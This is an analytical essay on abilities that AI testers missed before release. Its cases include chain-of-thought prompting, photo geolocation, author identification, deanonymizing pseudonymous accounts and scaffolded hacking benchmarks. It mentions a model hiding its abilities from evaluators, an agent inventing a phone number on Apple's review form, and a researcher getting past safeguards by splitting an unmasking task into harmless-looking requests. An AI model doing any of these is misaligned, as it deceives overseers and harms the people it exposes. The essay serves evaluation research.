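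About 20% of GPT-4o's proposals were still new after 5,000 rounds, so the search was incomplete. Repeated runs gave similar collections of tasks. Lu and colleagues present this as a sign of stability, but it could equally mean that a scientist keeps proposing the same kinds of task. When they made Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet the scientist, it found 2,873 new tasks for the same subject, including kinds that GPT-4o had not proposed. They recommend using several scientists, which should help, but several models may still miss the same kinds of task.

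The experiment also differed greatly from the conditions in which most hazards would arise. The tasks were single exchanges of text, with no tools or sequences of actions, and the scientist was looking for anything interesting and new, whether or not it was harmful. People who checked the results judged 92% of the tasks clear and valid, and they mostly agreed with the automatic scores. They agreed with the scores less often on tasks they rated very difficult, which is a problem because an unexpected ability is likely to show up on a difficult task.

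*Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues, 2026) proposes almost the opposite approach, with very few tasks, each long and carried out in the real world. People can step in when something irrelevant blocks the agent, and they read the record of what it did instead of relying on a score. In the first trial, the researchers asked Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, running in a scaffold called OpenClaw, to create a simple iPhone app and get it published in Apple's App Store.

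In about 45 minutes the agent wrote a breathing-exercise app, put a privacy policy online, completed Apple's forms and submitted the app, which Apple approved ten days later. People intervened five times, four times because of Apple's rules, the experimenters' own approval step or a software crash, and once because the agent had lost track of its login details. The trial cost about $1,000, of which $25 was spent on building and submitting the app and nearly all the rest on checking whether Apple had replied. Setting up the trial took another eight hours of work and $50.

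Tests of coding alone would not have shown that an agent could also complete the paperwork. An obvious misuse of the two skills together is to flood the App Store with junk apps, and Kapoor and colleagues warned Apple four weeks before publishing. They say that outside evaluations often find things that developers' own testers miss while concentrating on known threats. This trial is a modest example of that, though people still had to think of the task.

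A single success does not show how often the agent would succeed, and cost limits how many such trials anyone can run. Kapoor and colleagues list earlier trials that cost from under $100 to tens of thousands of dollars, including about $20,000 for an agent-built compiler (a program that translates code into a form a computer can run). At $1,000 a trial, a million dollars would pay for one trial on each of a thousand tasks. Whether results from so few tasks can support a forecast about the rest depends on how testers chose them.

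### What the evaluator is able to notice

A test can also miss an ability because the evaluator cannot recognise what the model has done. *What Lies Beyond Perception* (Mahran, 2026) models this limit mathematically. It treats the model and the evaluator as each sorting inputs into groups whose members they cannot tell apart. One is at least as sharp as the other if it can tell apart every pair of inputs that the other can.

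His worked example has 20 solutions to a problem, each with a final answer from 0 to 9 and reasoning that is either valid or flawed. A judge who reads only the final answer sorts them into ten groups. The judge sends the model a solution and accepts any reply with the same final answer. A model that misreads 8 as 3 must give the same reply to solutions ending in either number, so it will fail on one of them. A model that reads only final answers can pass every test, and so can one that also detects flawed reasoning. If the second model replies just as the first would, the judge cannot tell them apart.

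Mahran proves the general version. A model that can tell apart every pair of inputs its evaluator can tell apart is able to pass every test the evaluator can grade, so long as each question has an acceptable answer. A model that confuses two inputs the evaluator can tell apart will fail the echoing test on at least one of them, provided the evaluator tries both. A perfect score therefore sets a lower bound on what the model can distinguish, but no upper bound. Barnett and Thiergart reached a similar conclusion by considering how hard testers had tried to elicit an ability. In Mahran's version, the limit comes from the evaluator, so better prompts for the model will not raise the lower bound. An evaluator that can distinguish more inputs can raise it, and so can adding a second evaluator that misses different distinctions. For example, a judge who reads only the reasoning, working with the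 first evaluator, could tell all 20 solutions apart.

The proof relies on strong assumptions. The model must tell two inputs apart either completely or not at all, it must carry no memory from one question to the next, and the evaluator must try every input, which is impossible with so many combinations. With fewer inputs, the guarantee covers only those tested. If replies are random, a model that confuses two inputs can still pass on both with a probability of up to a quarter. The theory also doesn't cover whether a model could work out the replies the proof allows. Telling inputs apart is necessary for a task but far from sufficient, since a program that merely copies its input passes the echoing test.

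The lack of an upper bound matters most for a model that deliberately shows less than it can do, and Mahran concludes that a safety case based on behaviour alone has to assume that the model cooperates. But an evaluator can miss things even when a model isn't hiding its abilities. In the App Store trial, the agent invented a phone number for Apple's review form instead of asking for one. Apple approved the app, and a judge who checked only whether it was published would have recorded a success. Kapoor and colleagues found the false number because they read the logs.

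## Abilities users found in GPT-3 and its successors, 2020 to 2022

OpenAI described GPT-3 in a research paper in May 2020 and began letting people on a waiting list try the model that summer. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters, compared with 1.5 billion for GPT-2 the year before. OpenAI wanted outside developers to help it explore what the model could do, according to a July 2020 press report, *OpenAI’s new language generator GPT-3 is shockingly good—and completely mindless*. Within weeks, users had found that GPT-3 could write working web pages from a description and that, when prompted to write out the steps, it could solve arithmetic problems it usually got wrong.

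### A web page from a description

In July 2020 Sharif Shameem, co-founder of the company Debuild, showed a program on Twitter that used GPT-3 to write the code for web pages he described. Business Insider reported that one of his descriptions began with the Google logo, a search box and two light grey buttons. GPT-3 wrote the code in JSX, a form of JavaScript for laying out web pages, and the program displayed the result. On 17 July Shameem announced that he had built a functioning app in the same way.

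The essayist Gwern, who tested GPT-3 at length that summer, lists more of Shameem's examples, including a very simple to-do list and a request for five buttons, each with a random colour and a number from 1 to 10. The code often worked at once or needed only small repairs. The five buttons required a modest combination of skills, since GPT-3 had to interpret the English, set a colour in JSX, and write code that picks numbers at random.

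Other users connected GPT-3 to ordinary software. In *This changes everything* (2020), a Twitter thread of 18 July, Jordan Singer presented a plug-in for the design program Figma. GPT-3 wrote a rough outline of a screen, and conventional code turned the outline into a design and fetched photographs and icons. Testing GPT-3 alone could not have measured what the model and the plug-in did together.

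### Amodei's remark about a million people

Shameem's demonstration is probably the one behind a much-quoted remark by Dario Amodei, a co-founder of Anthropic and former vice president of research at OpenAI. *Emergent capabilities of large foundation models often surprise their creators* (Matuschak, 2023) reproduces the remark from a news report of a conference on generative AI. Amodei said OpenAI found while training GPT-3 that it could unexpectedly speak Italian and program in Python. After the release, OpenAI learned from a user's tweet that GPT-3 could also make websites in JavaScript. Amodei concluded that a developer has to put a model in front of a million people "before you discover some of the things that it can do". He worried that a company could make a model that was very good at cyberattacks without knowing it.

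The news report does not name the user. Shameem's posts fit the description, but Dynamically Typed's *One month in, GPT-3-powered OpenAI API demos take the web by storm* also lists similar code that Harley Turan got from GPT-3.

Whoever it was, the episode supports a weaker claim than the one in the remark. Shameem made his discovery while access was still by invitation, so it took far fewer than a million people, one of whom wanted to build web pages. The surprise was also fairly small, because OpenAI already knew that GPT-3 could write Python. Gwern notes that the launch page for the trial included a demonstration of code completion, and in an interview with the investment firm a16z, Amodei said Python was what had really surprised him. A tester who had listed programming among GPT-3's abilities would only have needed to ask for code in another language.

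*AI governance challenges part 1*, by the European think tank CFG, quotes Amodei in support of the view that testing for specific capabilities is not enough to protect the public. Its main example is ChatGPT, which reached a million users within five days. Some of them found that it gave absurd replies to certain words. When asked to repeat "TheNitromeFan", for example, it replied with the number 128. Testers had missed this malfunction, but it gave nobody a new ability. GPT-3's users had found a much better example in 2020.

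### Writing out the steps

OpenAI's paper had reported that GPT-3 failed at most simple multiplication. According to Gwern's *NN Inner Monologue*, early users found a way around this in July 2020, including players of AI Dungeon, a text adventure game that ran on the model. They wrote a dialogue in which a fictional character worked through the problem one step at a time, and GPT-3 then got answers right that it had been getting wrong.

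Enthusiasts had been discussing chain-of-thought prompting since the summer of 2020, and several groups rediscovered it before researchers at Google gave it that name in January 2022. Matuschak, in *Chain-of-thought reasoning*, dates the discovery to a year and a half after the GPT-3 paper, which is correct only for the first thorough measurements.

In an example from the Google paper, a cafeteria has 23 apples, uses 20 for lunch and buys 6 more. A model that had to answer immediately gave 27. When the prompt included a similar problem with its solution written out step by step, the model gave the steps 23 − 20 = 3 and 3 + 6 = 9.

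GPT-3 does a fixed amount of computation for each token it produces. To answer at once, it has to subtract, hold the result (3) internally, and add before it writes anything. If it writes the 3 down first, it can read the number when producing the next token, and only the addition remains. Gwern compares the written text to a working memory. He suggests that models did not write out their steps by default because people rarely show their working in the text that models learn from.

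Errors also compound along a chain of steps. If each of n independent steps succeeds with probability P, all of them succeed with probability P^n. With five steps, the chance that all succeed is 59% if each has a 90% chance, and 95% if each has a 99% chance. Making each step a little easier can therefore make the final answer much more likely to be correct.

### How large the gains were

Wei, Wang and colleagues at Google made the measurements for *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2022). Before each arithmetic question, they gave the model eight solved examples, either with only the answers or with the steps written out. They tested text-davinci-002, a later version of GPT-3; Codex, OpenAI's model for writing code; and Google's LaMDA. A later version of the paper added Google's PaLM. MultiArith is a set of school word problems that need more than one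 operation, and GSM8K is a harder set. Each cell below gives the percentage correct when the examples had only answers, then when they included steps.

| Model | One-step problems | MultiArith | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3, text-davinci-002 | 90.9 → 88.8 | 33.8 → 91.7 | 15.6 → 46.9 |
| Codex | 93.1 → 91.8 | 44.0 → 96.2 | 19.7 → 63.1 |
| PaLM, 540 billion parameters | 94.1 → 94.1 | 42.2 → 94.7 | 17.9 → 56.9 |
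| LaMDA, 137 billion | 73.2 → 76.2 | 7.6 → 44.9 | 6.5 → 14.3 |
| GPT-3, 6.7 billion | 13.5 → 3.9 | 4.5 → 2.8 | 4.0 → 2.4 |

The large GPT-3 model could already do single operations but could not reliably combine them. Errors compounding across steps explain little of this. If each step succeeded 91% of the time, the overall success rate would fall to 34% only after about eleven steps, and these short problems need only a few. The greater obstacle seems to have been doing several operations without writing anything down.

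Wei and colleagues found that, on a small puzzle, the gain depended on writing the steps in words before the answer. The puzzle asks the model to join the last letters of the words in a name, so that "Amy Brown" becomes "yn". LaMDA solved 5.8% of these when the examples gave only answers and 77.5% when they included steps. Two further tests ruled out other explanations. LaMDA solved 7.2% when a row of dots replaced the steps in the examples, which gave it extra computation but no reasoning, and none when the steps came after the answer.

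PaLM solved nearly all the two-word names when its examples included intermediate steps, compared with 7.6% when they didn't. With steps, it also solved 94.8% of three-word names and 63% of four-word names, although the names in its examples had only two words. Wei and colleagues call these toy tasks because the examples had already shown the model exactly what to do.

In *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners*, Kojima, Gu and colleagues (2022) gave the model no examples. They added the sentence "Let's think step by step" after the question, then passed the model's reasoning back to it and asked for the final answer. With text-davinci-002, this raised the score on MultiArith from 17.7% to 78.7% and on GSM8K from 10.4% to 40.7%. PaLM's scores on the same two tests rose from 25.5% to 66.1% and from 12.5% to 43.0%. On a puzzle that involved joining the last letters of four words, text-davinci-002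 went from 0.2% to 57.6%. On MultiArith, the added sentence helped far more than eight solved examples without steps, which had raised the same model's score only to 33.8%.

Accuracy on MultiArith depended on the wording of the phrase. Of the 16 phrases that Kojima and colleagues tried, the single word "First," did almost as well as the best, "Let's think" reached 57.5%, and "Abrakadabra!" did slightly worse than using no phrase.

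Some of the other gains were smaller than they looked. On StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions, the score rose from 12.7% to 54.8% with step-by-step reasoning, but the increase came from the format of the answers. When Kojima and colleagues requested the final answer in a plainer form, the model scored 54.3% without the steps and 52.3% with them. Arithmetic scores improved with the steps under both forms.

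These figures also come from a model that OpenAI had trained further since 2020, on data up to June 2021. But Kojima and colleagues found large increases in the original GPT-3 as well, so the later training cannot be the only cause.

### Why a list of dangerous tasks would have missed it

Nobody could do serious harm with a to-do list or a sum about apples, but the added sentence could help with any task that a model fails because it has to join several steps in one go, such as planning a break-in. If a tester in 2020 had drawn up a list of dangerous tasks and asked GPT-3 for a direct answer to each, the tester would have recorded a failure on most tasks with many steps. Nothing on the list would have shown that the way the tester asked was the cause. Shameem's discovery added one ability to those already known, while a better way of asking casts doubt on every earlier failure.

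Under the rule set out earlier, the web pages count as a new combination of skills. Chain-of-thought prompting counts as better elicitation, because OpenAI had already tested GPT-3 on arithmetic. But the two categories overlap considerably, since chain-of-thought prompting worked by letting the model combine skills it already had.

The link to hazards is an inference, because neither group of researchers tested a dangerous task. Their results also suggest that step-by-step reasoning would have added little to a request for a single dangerous fact, since it did not help the largest models with one-step problems and slightly lowered text-davinci-002's score on a test of common sense. A model that got 41% of school mathematics problems right was also unlikely to plan a complicated crime well, so the danger in 2022 was probably small.

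OpenAI might well have found chain-of-thought prompting before release by running a longer trial with inventive outsiders, since hobbyists found it within weeks and had no special access. Skilled testers could still have missed it. Wei and colleagues report that two of them, despite their best efforts, failed to write a chain-of-thought prompt that got a model to reverse a list of five items, while a third wrote one that solved the task perfectly. Trials on small models would also have misled a developer, because chain-of-thought prompting lowered every score of the 6.7-billion-parameter GPT-3 in the table.

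Users found that OpenAI's tests had underrated GPT-3 in other ways. Gwern cites a 2021 finding by Reynolds and McDonell that GPT-3 translated French to English better when the prompt contained only labels for the two languages than when it included OpenAI's ten examples. OpenAI had also reported that GPT-3 scored below chance on a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, but better prompts raised the score above 70%. Gwern, as well as Wei and colleagues, concluded that a failed test does not set an upper limit on a model's abilities, a point Barnett and Thiergart later made explicit.

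### After 2022

Developers soon made the technique part of training. Gwern writes that by 2023 it was standard to train models on step-by-step text from other models, which brought large gains. According to Quanta Magazine (2026), every "large reasoning model" learns to produce a chain of thought during training. Testers no longer have to know the right sentence to prompt written steps, so ordinary tests before release now include their benefit. The gap that GPT-3's users found has largely closed, but better scaffolds and larger token budgets have since opened others, and it is still debated whether overhangs in general have shrunk.

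Testers can also read a model's written steps, but they cannot fully rely on them. Melanie Mitchell, an AI researcher at the Santa Fe Institute, told Quanta Magazine that the steps improve results but may not be faithful to what happens inside the model. Newer designs may also do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Slashdot's *OpenAI's New Reasoning Technique Alarms AI Safety Experts* (2026) relays a report that OpenAI's Astra model would use "recurrent depth", which lets it reason outside the usual sequence of steps. GPT-3 needed written steps because it had no other working memory. A model that can store intermediate results internally would need them less, and its testers would have less to check.

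## Finding where a photo was taken and who wrote a text

On 16 April 2025, OpenAI released o3 and o4-mini, two reasoning models that could use tools between the steps of their reasoning. According to OpenAI's *Thinking with images* (2025), they could search the web and could crop, enlarge and rotate a user's picture while reasoning about it. On 17 April, BGR (2025) reported that users were giving ChatGPT ordinary photos and getting back the location. The pictures included restaurant menus and selfies, according to TechSpot, which also mentions a worry about doxxing, or publishing someone's private details, such as a home address, so that others can harass them.

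### How o3 placed a photo of a quiet street

The programmer Simon Willison (2025), in *Watching o3 guess a photo’s location is surreal, dystopian and wildly entertaining*, gives a worked example. He photographed the view from a bar near his home in El Granada, a small town on the Californian coast. The picture showed a house with a picket fence, two parked vehicles, some orange flowers and a line of hills. He asked o3 to guess the location, and it worked on the problem for nearly seven minutes. Several ordinary skills went into the answer:

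- Inspecting the image. o3 cropped and enlarged parts of the photo about 25 times, and made out a number plate in the standard Californian design.
- Recognising plants. It identified California poppies and an olive tree.
- Geographical knowledge. It associated low pastel cottages with the beach towns between Santa Cruz and Pismo, and green hills without snow with the ranges just behind them.
- Reasoning. Each clue fitted many places, but only a few villages on the coastal highway fitted all of them.

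o3 did not visibly use web search, the other skill it could have used. It first guessed Cambria, about 200 miles from where the photo was taken. It added that its next guess would be the area of Half Moon Bay and El Granada, which was correct.

That second guess is weaker evidence than it looks, because Willison later discovered that o3 had been given his approximate location. He repeated the test with photos from rural Madagascar and Buenos Aires, after removing any location data stored in the files, and still got convincing answers. Willison's *o3 Beats a Master-Level Geoguessr Player* (2025) describes a more demanding trial. Sam Patterson, a strong player of GeoGuessr, an online game in which players work out locations from pictures, played five rounds against o3. The model came closer in only two rounds but narrowly won on total score. Patterson also planted false coordinates in some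 files, and o3 rejected a set that put an Andean coffee region in suburban Bangkok.

OpenAI may have trained o3 to identify where photos were taken. When one user sent it five landscape photos with only the unfinished message "This picture was taken", o3 tried to work out where and when in three cases. If OpenAI did train o3 this way, the capability was less accidental than it seemed to the people who found it.

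### What OpenAI had tested before release

OpenAI had tested for this ability 19 months earlier. Its *GPT-4V(ision) System Card* (2023), which describes the safety tests for its first widely available model that could take images, reports a test of geolocation on public sets of photos. The model usually could not narrow a location down further than the city. OpenAI wrote that geolocation could expose people who did not want to be found, but that this limit made anyone less likely to find a precise location "via the model alone".

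OpenAI had also warned in its system card for GPT-4 that people might try to identify individuals by "combining capabilities" of the model and using outside data. It reported, for example, that GPT-4 could connect a Rutgers University email address with a New Jersey phone number by reasoning about where the university is.

The system card for o3 and o4-mini, from OpenAI (2025), reports no test of geolocation, although its first page says the models can crop images and search the web. The most extensive tests concern biological and chemical weapons, hacking, and AI research. The closest privacy test measured whether the models refused to name a person in a photo. o3 refused 95% of the time when testers tried to trick it, compared with 77% for its predecessor, o1. But refusing to name people does little to protect them if the model will identify their street from the photo. OpenAI may have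 tested geolocation again without publishing the result.

PetaPixel's *ChatGPT Is Scary Good at Guessing the Location of a Photo* (2025) reproduces a statement that OpenAI gave the news site TechCrunch after the trend spread. OpenAI described identifying where photos were taken as useful, for example in emergency response. It said it had trained the models to refuse requests for private or sensitive information, had added safeguards against identifying private individuals in images, and was monitoring for abuse. It did not announce any new restriction on locating photos.

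OpenAI had therefore partly anticipated this combination. It had named the task and the harm, but its 2023 result applied to a model that could neither crop an image nor search the web. In 2025, a tester concerned about privacy could have found the problem by repeating the old test with the new tools.

The new tools may not have been decisive, either, and much of what changed in April 2025 was that people noticed the capability. Tom's Hardware's *ChatGPT is now a potent tool for finding the locations of photos* reports that TechCrunch found GPT-4o, an older model that could not reason with images in this way, gave the same correct answer as o3 "more often than not". Willison also had impressive results from two Claude models that could not zoom in.

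### How accurate the models were

Testing geolocation on landmarks and street scenes makes it look easier than it would be for a stalker, who is more likely to have a selfie. For *Doxing via the Lens*, Luo, Lu and colleagues (2025) therefore took 500 photos with iPhones in and around six Californian cities. They staged more than 100 scenes, including selfies, and sorted the photos by risk. Low-risk photos showed an identifiable person away from home, medium-risk photos showed a home without a person, and high-risk photos showed both. They also included a separate group that showed the surroundings only in reflections, because a stalker had found a Japanese singer's home from the reflection in her eyes.

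Luo and colleagues asked 13 models for an address. For comparison, they recruited 268 people online who could search the web but had little experience of such puzzles. An answer counted as precise if it fell within 1,850 feet (564 metres) of the right place, the distance California's privacy law uses to define sensitive location data. The table gives results for a single guess. The median error covers only the photos that received a usable answer.

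| | Gave a usable answer | Within 564 metres, of all photos | Median error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-expert people | 99% | 6.0% | 37 km |
| GPT-4o | 13% | 6.0% | 0.4 km |
| GPT-4.1 | 83% | 13.8% | 6.1 km |
| o3 | 81% | 14.7% | 5.5 km |
| GPT-5 | 78% | 17.4% | 4.4 km |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 85% | 19.7% | 4.6 km |

With three guesses, o3 reached 20% and GPT-5 reached 22%. These success rates are low for any one photo, but even with a single guess both models did more than twice as well as the volunteers. A stalker with thirty photos of the same person also gets thirty chances, though he would still have to work out which answers were right. Averaged over the models, accuracy fell by about 11 percentage points from low-risk to medium-risk photos and by another 3 points for high-risk ones.

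GPT-4.1 did almost as well as o3 despite not being a reasoning model, which again suggests that most of the ability was already there without reasoning training. GPT-4o scored poorly more because it often gave no address than because it lacked the ability to locate photos. When Luo and colleagues told it to go through the visual clues before answering, it gave an address for 74% of the photos it had not given one for before, and 11.6% of those photos now had a precise answer. A tester who asked GPT-4o only the plain question would have badly underrated its ability, much as OpenAI had underrated GPT-3's ability at arithmetic.

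Luo and colleagues separated the skills by having one model list the clues in a photo and a second model name the place from that list. Among photos that the models had already been able to answer, this improved precise accuracy by an average of 6 percentage points over step-by-step prompting alone. The clues that models relied on most included architecture, vegetation, light, number plates, street signs and rubbish bins. This variety makes the capability hard to suppress, because blurring the obvious clues left others in the picture. Other safeguards also fell short. A commercial-style content filter labelled every input safe, and models instructed to protect privacy refused harmless requests but still answered some risky ones.

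The study's main photos all came from one state, and it compared the models with amateurs, so it does not show that models beat a skilled investigator. OpenAI has since withdrawn o3 from ChatGPT, and the other models in the table are from 2025 or earlier.

Work in 2026 has mostly taken the capability as given. Privacy International's *Nowhere to Hide?*, part of an AISI-funded project, describes possible consequences, including covert surveillance, discriminatory policing and the sale of inferred locations. *Steering Vision-Language Models for Visual-Contextual Privacy in Location Disclosure* (2026) studies what models tend to disclose. In its experiments, a model is shown a photo and told to choose how precise a location is appropriate to disclose. Follow-up messages ask for more detail, and one version hides the request in a picture of a blank numbered list.

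### Personal details and authors

Text contains similar clues. For example, someone might write in February that the tram was late on their daughter's first day of Year 7. Australian schools start the year around then and call the class for twelve-year-olds Year 7, and Melbourne is the Australian city best known for trams. The writer probably lives in Melbourne, although they never named the city.

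*Beyond Memorization* (Staab et al., 2023) found that language models could infer personal attributes from what people post online. According to *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson et al., 2026), the models did not necessarily see anything that a skilled investigator would miss, but they did the work far more cheaply. Attribute inference is therefore better described as a known skill that became cheaper than as a new one. The skill is familiar from detective dramas, so the test would have been easy to think of.

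Recognising a particular author is a narrower skill. Some users of GPT-4's base model, the version that OpenAI had not yet trained to behave as an assistant, reported that it had recognised their writing. Eric Drexler, known for his early work on nanotechnology, tried to use it as a writing aid, and the character it was playing kept insisting that the text was by Drexler. A programmer who gave it two draft paragraphs of a blog post soon got back a link containing her name. These are anecdotes, without a count of how often the model named the wrong person. They suggest why testers might miss the ability, since neither user had asked who the author was, and a chat model that has learned not to speculate might never name an author unprompted.

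In *I can never talk to an AI anonymously again*, the journalist Kelsey Piper (2026) describes a more careful test. Whenever a new model comes out, she pastes in some of her unpublished writing and asks who wrote it. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 named her from 125 words of a draft column, while ChatGPT and Gemini each named a different writer. Opus 4.7 also named her from a school progress report, a film review, about 500 words of a fantasy novel and a university application essay she had written 15 years earlier. Piper had turned off the features that could have revealed her identity, and a friend got the same result on his own computer.

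One of Kelsey Piper's readers objected that the model might have learned from its training text that she plays this guessing game, and so guessed her whenever a passage seemed roughly right. Other people's results make that unlikely to be the whole explanation. In *Claude knows who you are* (2026), Patrick Stevens, who calls himself a very minor internet personality, found that Opus 4.7 reliably identified him too. FlowingData's *Writing style as your digital fingerprint* (2026) reports that the model needed 1,132 words of an unpublished novel to identify the columnist Megan McArdle, and fewer of a eulogy she had given. Semafor's *AI tools are making online anonymity increasingly difficult* (2026) reports that Tom Chivers was also identified, but he used a passage from his 2019 book, which the model may simply have read.

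The model failed when Stevens gave it a much shorter part of another blogger's post. It also could not identify Piper's friends who publish little under their own names from passages they had written, though in one case it guessed two other members of the same private chat group. It often explained its correct answers badly. For example, it claimed that a film Piper had reviewed was a favourite of a movement she belongs to. A tester therefore could not learn from the model's reasoning which features of Piper's prose had identified her.

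Piper told the model not to search the web, so it relied mostly on one skill, matching style and subject to authors in its training data, rather than a combination. An earlier version, Opus 4.6, had attributed her film review to somebody else. The new ability came from the change in model, and a tester with unpublished drafts could have found it in an afternoon before release.

### Matching pseudonymous accounts at scale

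Most people who post under a pseudonym have not published enough for a model to recognise their style, but they have usually given hints about their job, city and interests. A patient person could collect these hints and search for someone who fits them. Lermen and colleagues tested whether AI agents could do this unaided.

The researchers started with 338 users of Hacker News, a technology forum, who had linked their profiles to LinkedIn, where people list their careers under their real names. A model summarised each user's posts, and the researchers removed names, links and other direct identifiers. An agent with web search then tried to identify each person. It correctly identified 226 of them (67%), named the wrong person 25 times and gave no name for the rest, so 90% of the names it gave were correct. Each attempt cost between $1 and $4 and took minutes, where an investigator might need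 hours.

In a second experiment, Lermen and colleagues matched Hacker News accounts to LinkedIn profiles. Using a fixed collection of candidates let them measure what each step of the attack contributed. The attack extracts identifying details from posts, searches for candidates with similar details, reasons about the best few, and assigns a confidence level to its answer. The researchers set the required confidence level so that 99% of answers were correct, then measured recall, the share of true matches found. An older statistical method had a recall of 0.1%. Using a language model for extraction and search raised this to 4.4%, and adding the reasoning step raised it to 45.1%.

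This is among the clearest measurements of a skill combination on this subject. Someone who tested only extraction and search would have concluded that 19 in 20 users were safe.

The test accounts were probably easier to identify than most, as Lermen and colleagues acknowledge, because people who link to their LinkedIn page are not trying to hide. On a harder task, matching Reddit users across film discussion groups, recall at 99% precision was only 2.8%. The main tests also assumed that every account had a match among the candidates. If only one account in a hundred had a match, the attack would find about 45 of the 100 true matches among 10,000 accounts. In the Hacker News test, it named the wrong person for roughly one account in 220. At that rate it would also produce about 45 false matches, so about half of its answers would be wrong. An angry crowd might act on those answers even if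 the error rate deterred a stalker, and the people it wrongly named would suffer.

Lermen and colleagues attribute the danger to lower cost rather than superhuman insight, and earlier research supports them. Latanya Sweeney had shown long before that postcode, birth date and sex were enough to single out 87% of Americans, and other researchers had matched anonymous Netflix ratings to public film reviews. A privacy-minded tester could have predicted this attack, since OpenAI had outlined it in the GPT-4 system card. But without building the whole system, the tester would have found it much harder to predict that the last step would multiply recall tenfold.

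Blocking this kind of identification may be harder still. Anthropic had released partly redacted interviews with 125 scientists about their use of AI. A researcher named Li tried to identify 24 of them with a model and succeeded with 6. Li avoided the model's safeguards by splitting the job into separate requests that each looked harmless, such as finding papers on a given topic. Lermen and colleagues then tried 33 of the scientists without splitting the job. They judged that their agent had identified 9 and got 2 wrong, though they could not fully verify the matches. The agent refused or gave no name for the other 22. A model can refuse a request that openly asks it to unmask someone, but a search for published papers does not reveal that purpose to a safeguard that examines one request at a time.

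## Hacking tests repeated with better scaffolds and larger budgets

The people who worked out where photographs were taken or identified anonymous writers often had newer models or tools than the original testers, so it is hard to tell how much those testers missed. The comparison is cleaner for hacking, because researchers have run the same tests on the same models with different set-ups.

### Project Naptime

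In 2024 Meta released CyberSecEval 2, a set of security tests on which every language model tested did badly. In the tests about memory errors, the model read a program's source code and had to reply with one string of input that would make the program misbehave. It could not write out its reasoning, run the program or revise an answer that was nearly right. Meta's researchers concluded that models in their present state were unlikely to disrupt hacking or defence.

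Glazunov and Brand (2024), of Google's Project Zero security research team, objected that people find such flaws by making a guess, testing it and adjusting it. They built a scaffold called Naptime, with a code browser, a Python interpreter for exact calculations, a debugger for watching the program run, and an automatic check of the result. Each attempt could take up to 16 steps. The table gives average scores on the buffer-overflow tests, where an overlong input spills into neighbouring memory.

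| Model | Plain prompt, one try | Plain prompt, 20 tries | Naptime, one try | Naptime, 20 tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 2% | 20% | 71% | 100% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 1% | 2% | 40% | 99% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 0% | 1% | 1% | 26% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 1% | 19% | 4% | 21% |

Project Zero's headline figure of a twentyfold gain compares Meta's published score of 5% for GPT-4 Turbo with the 100% the model reached in ten Naptime attempts. Retrying explains a small part of that gain. Twenty tries with the plain prompt raised the score only to 20%, and every one of those successes earned half marks for an input of about the right length, which varied guesses will sometimes produce by chance.

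GPT-3.5 Turbo gained almost nothing from the Naptime scaffold. To use it, a model has to request the right code, write working Python, run the program and report the result. Smaller models could not reliably do all of this in one attempt. Gemini 1.5 Flash was held back by its prompt, which never mentioned exploiting a flaw. When Glazunov and Brand added a sentence that mentioned this, the model's score over 20 tries rose from 26% to as much as 72%.

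The gains on a second set of memory tests were smaller than they looked. The top score rose from 24% to 76%, but many of the programs had an accidental flaw that a single unexpected character could trigger. Glazunov and Brand removed the flaw and used the same crash detector for both the plain prompt and Naptime. On one try, GPT-4 Turbo then scored 26% with the plain prompt and 32% with Naptime. Over 20 tries, it scored 32% and 55%.

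They also cautioned that real security research is much harder than these exercises, which always contain a bug to find. But in *From Naptime to Big Sleep*, Willison describes how Project Zero used Naptime's successor to find a previously unreported flaw in SQLite, a database program, in time for it to be fixed before release. The successor ran on Gemini 1.5 Pro, which had scored 1% with the plain prompt.

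### Three scores on InterCode-CTF

*InterCode* (2023) introduced a set of 100 capture-the-flag tasks from picoCTF, a high-school-level practice site. Google DeepMind later reported a score of 29% on these tasks, the developers of the EnIGMA scaffold reported 72%, and Turtayev, Petrov and colleagues (2024) reported 95% in *Hacking CTFs with Plain Agents*.

These figures aren't directly comparable. DeepMind tested its own Gemini 1.0, while the 95% came from OpenAI models, and GPT-4 had already solved 40 of the 100 tasks in the original study. Turtayev and colleagues also dropped 15 of the 100 tasks that they considered unsolvable in their setting, mostly because the tasks needed websites that were no longer available. If EnIGMA failed all 15, its 72 successes would be 85% of the remaining tasks.

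Runs of a single model, GPT-4o, on the same 85 tasks show the scaffold's effect more clearly. In a set-up close to the original, GPT-4o could issue ten commands, see its last five, and read only 500 characters of each result. It solved 26 tasks with one try and 43 with up to ten. Turtayev and colleagues then gave it more turns, a fuller history and more hacking tools, and had it plan and write down a thought before each command. With these changes and up to five tries, GPT-4o solved 79 tasks, 53 more than it had with one try in the earlier set-up. When the newer o1-preview wrote the plan instead, the total rose by two to 81, the reported 95%.

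A newer model did matter more in the poor set-up, where o1-preview solved 49 tasks in one try. But in the same set-up, GPT-4o solved fewer tasks than the older GPT-4, which solved 40. The better scaffold also fixed some problems that had little to do with hacking. Agents had often found the hidden string but run out of turns before submitting it. When the researchers removed the feature that made GPT-4o format its commands and answers correctly, the final version solved eight fewer tasks.

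GPT-4o may also have seen some of the answers in training. An agent occasionally submitted the answer to a different task, and when Turtayev and colleagues told it to submit answers without solving anything, it got nine right. Seven of these may have been easy rather than memorized. Even if all nine came from memory and are subtracted only from the later score, GPT-4o would still have gone from 26 tasks to 70.

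### Larger token budgets

A token limit can completely hide a model's ability. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026) describes a security quiz that allowed GPT-5.4 five tokens per answer. The service running the model accepted no limit below 16, so it returned an error for all 2,189 questions. The grading program searched the error messages for the letters A to D and reported a score of 0.3%. With a limit of 16 tokens, GPT-5.4 scored 81.4%.

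More often, a limit stops a model partway through its work. McFadyen and colleagues studied this with 12 models from OpenAI and Anthropic and seven benchmarks, although only two of the models took all seven. Besides raising the budgets, they had a model replace the earlier part of a long run with its own summary once the text passed 130,000 tokens, and they let it submit up to 999 answers. A second model ended the run if three answers in a row amounted to the same thing. On five of the benchmarks, they compared the usual published budget with a larger one:

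| Benchmark | Usual budget, tokens | Larger budget | Average gain, points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath (hard mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
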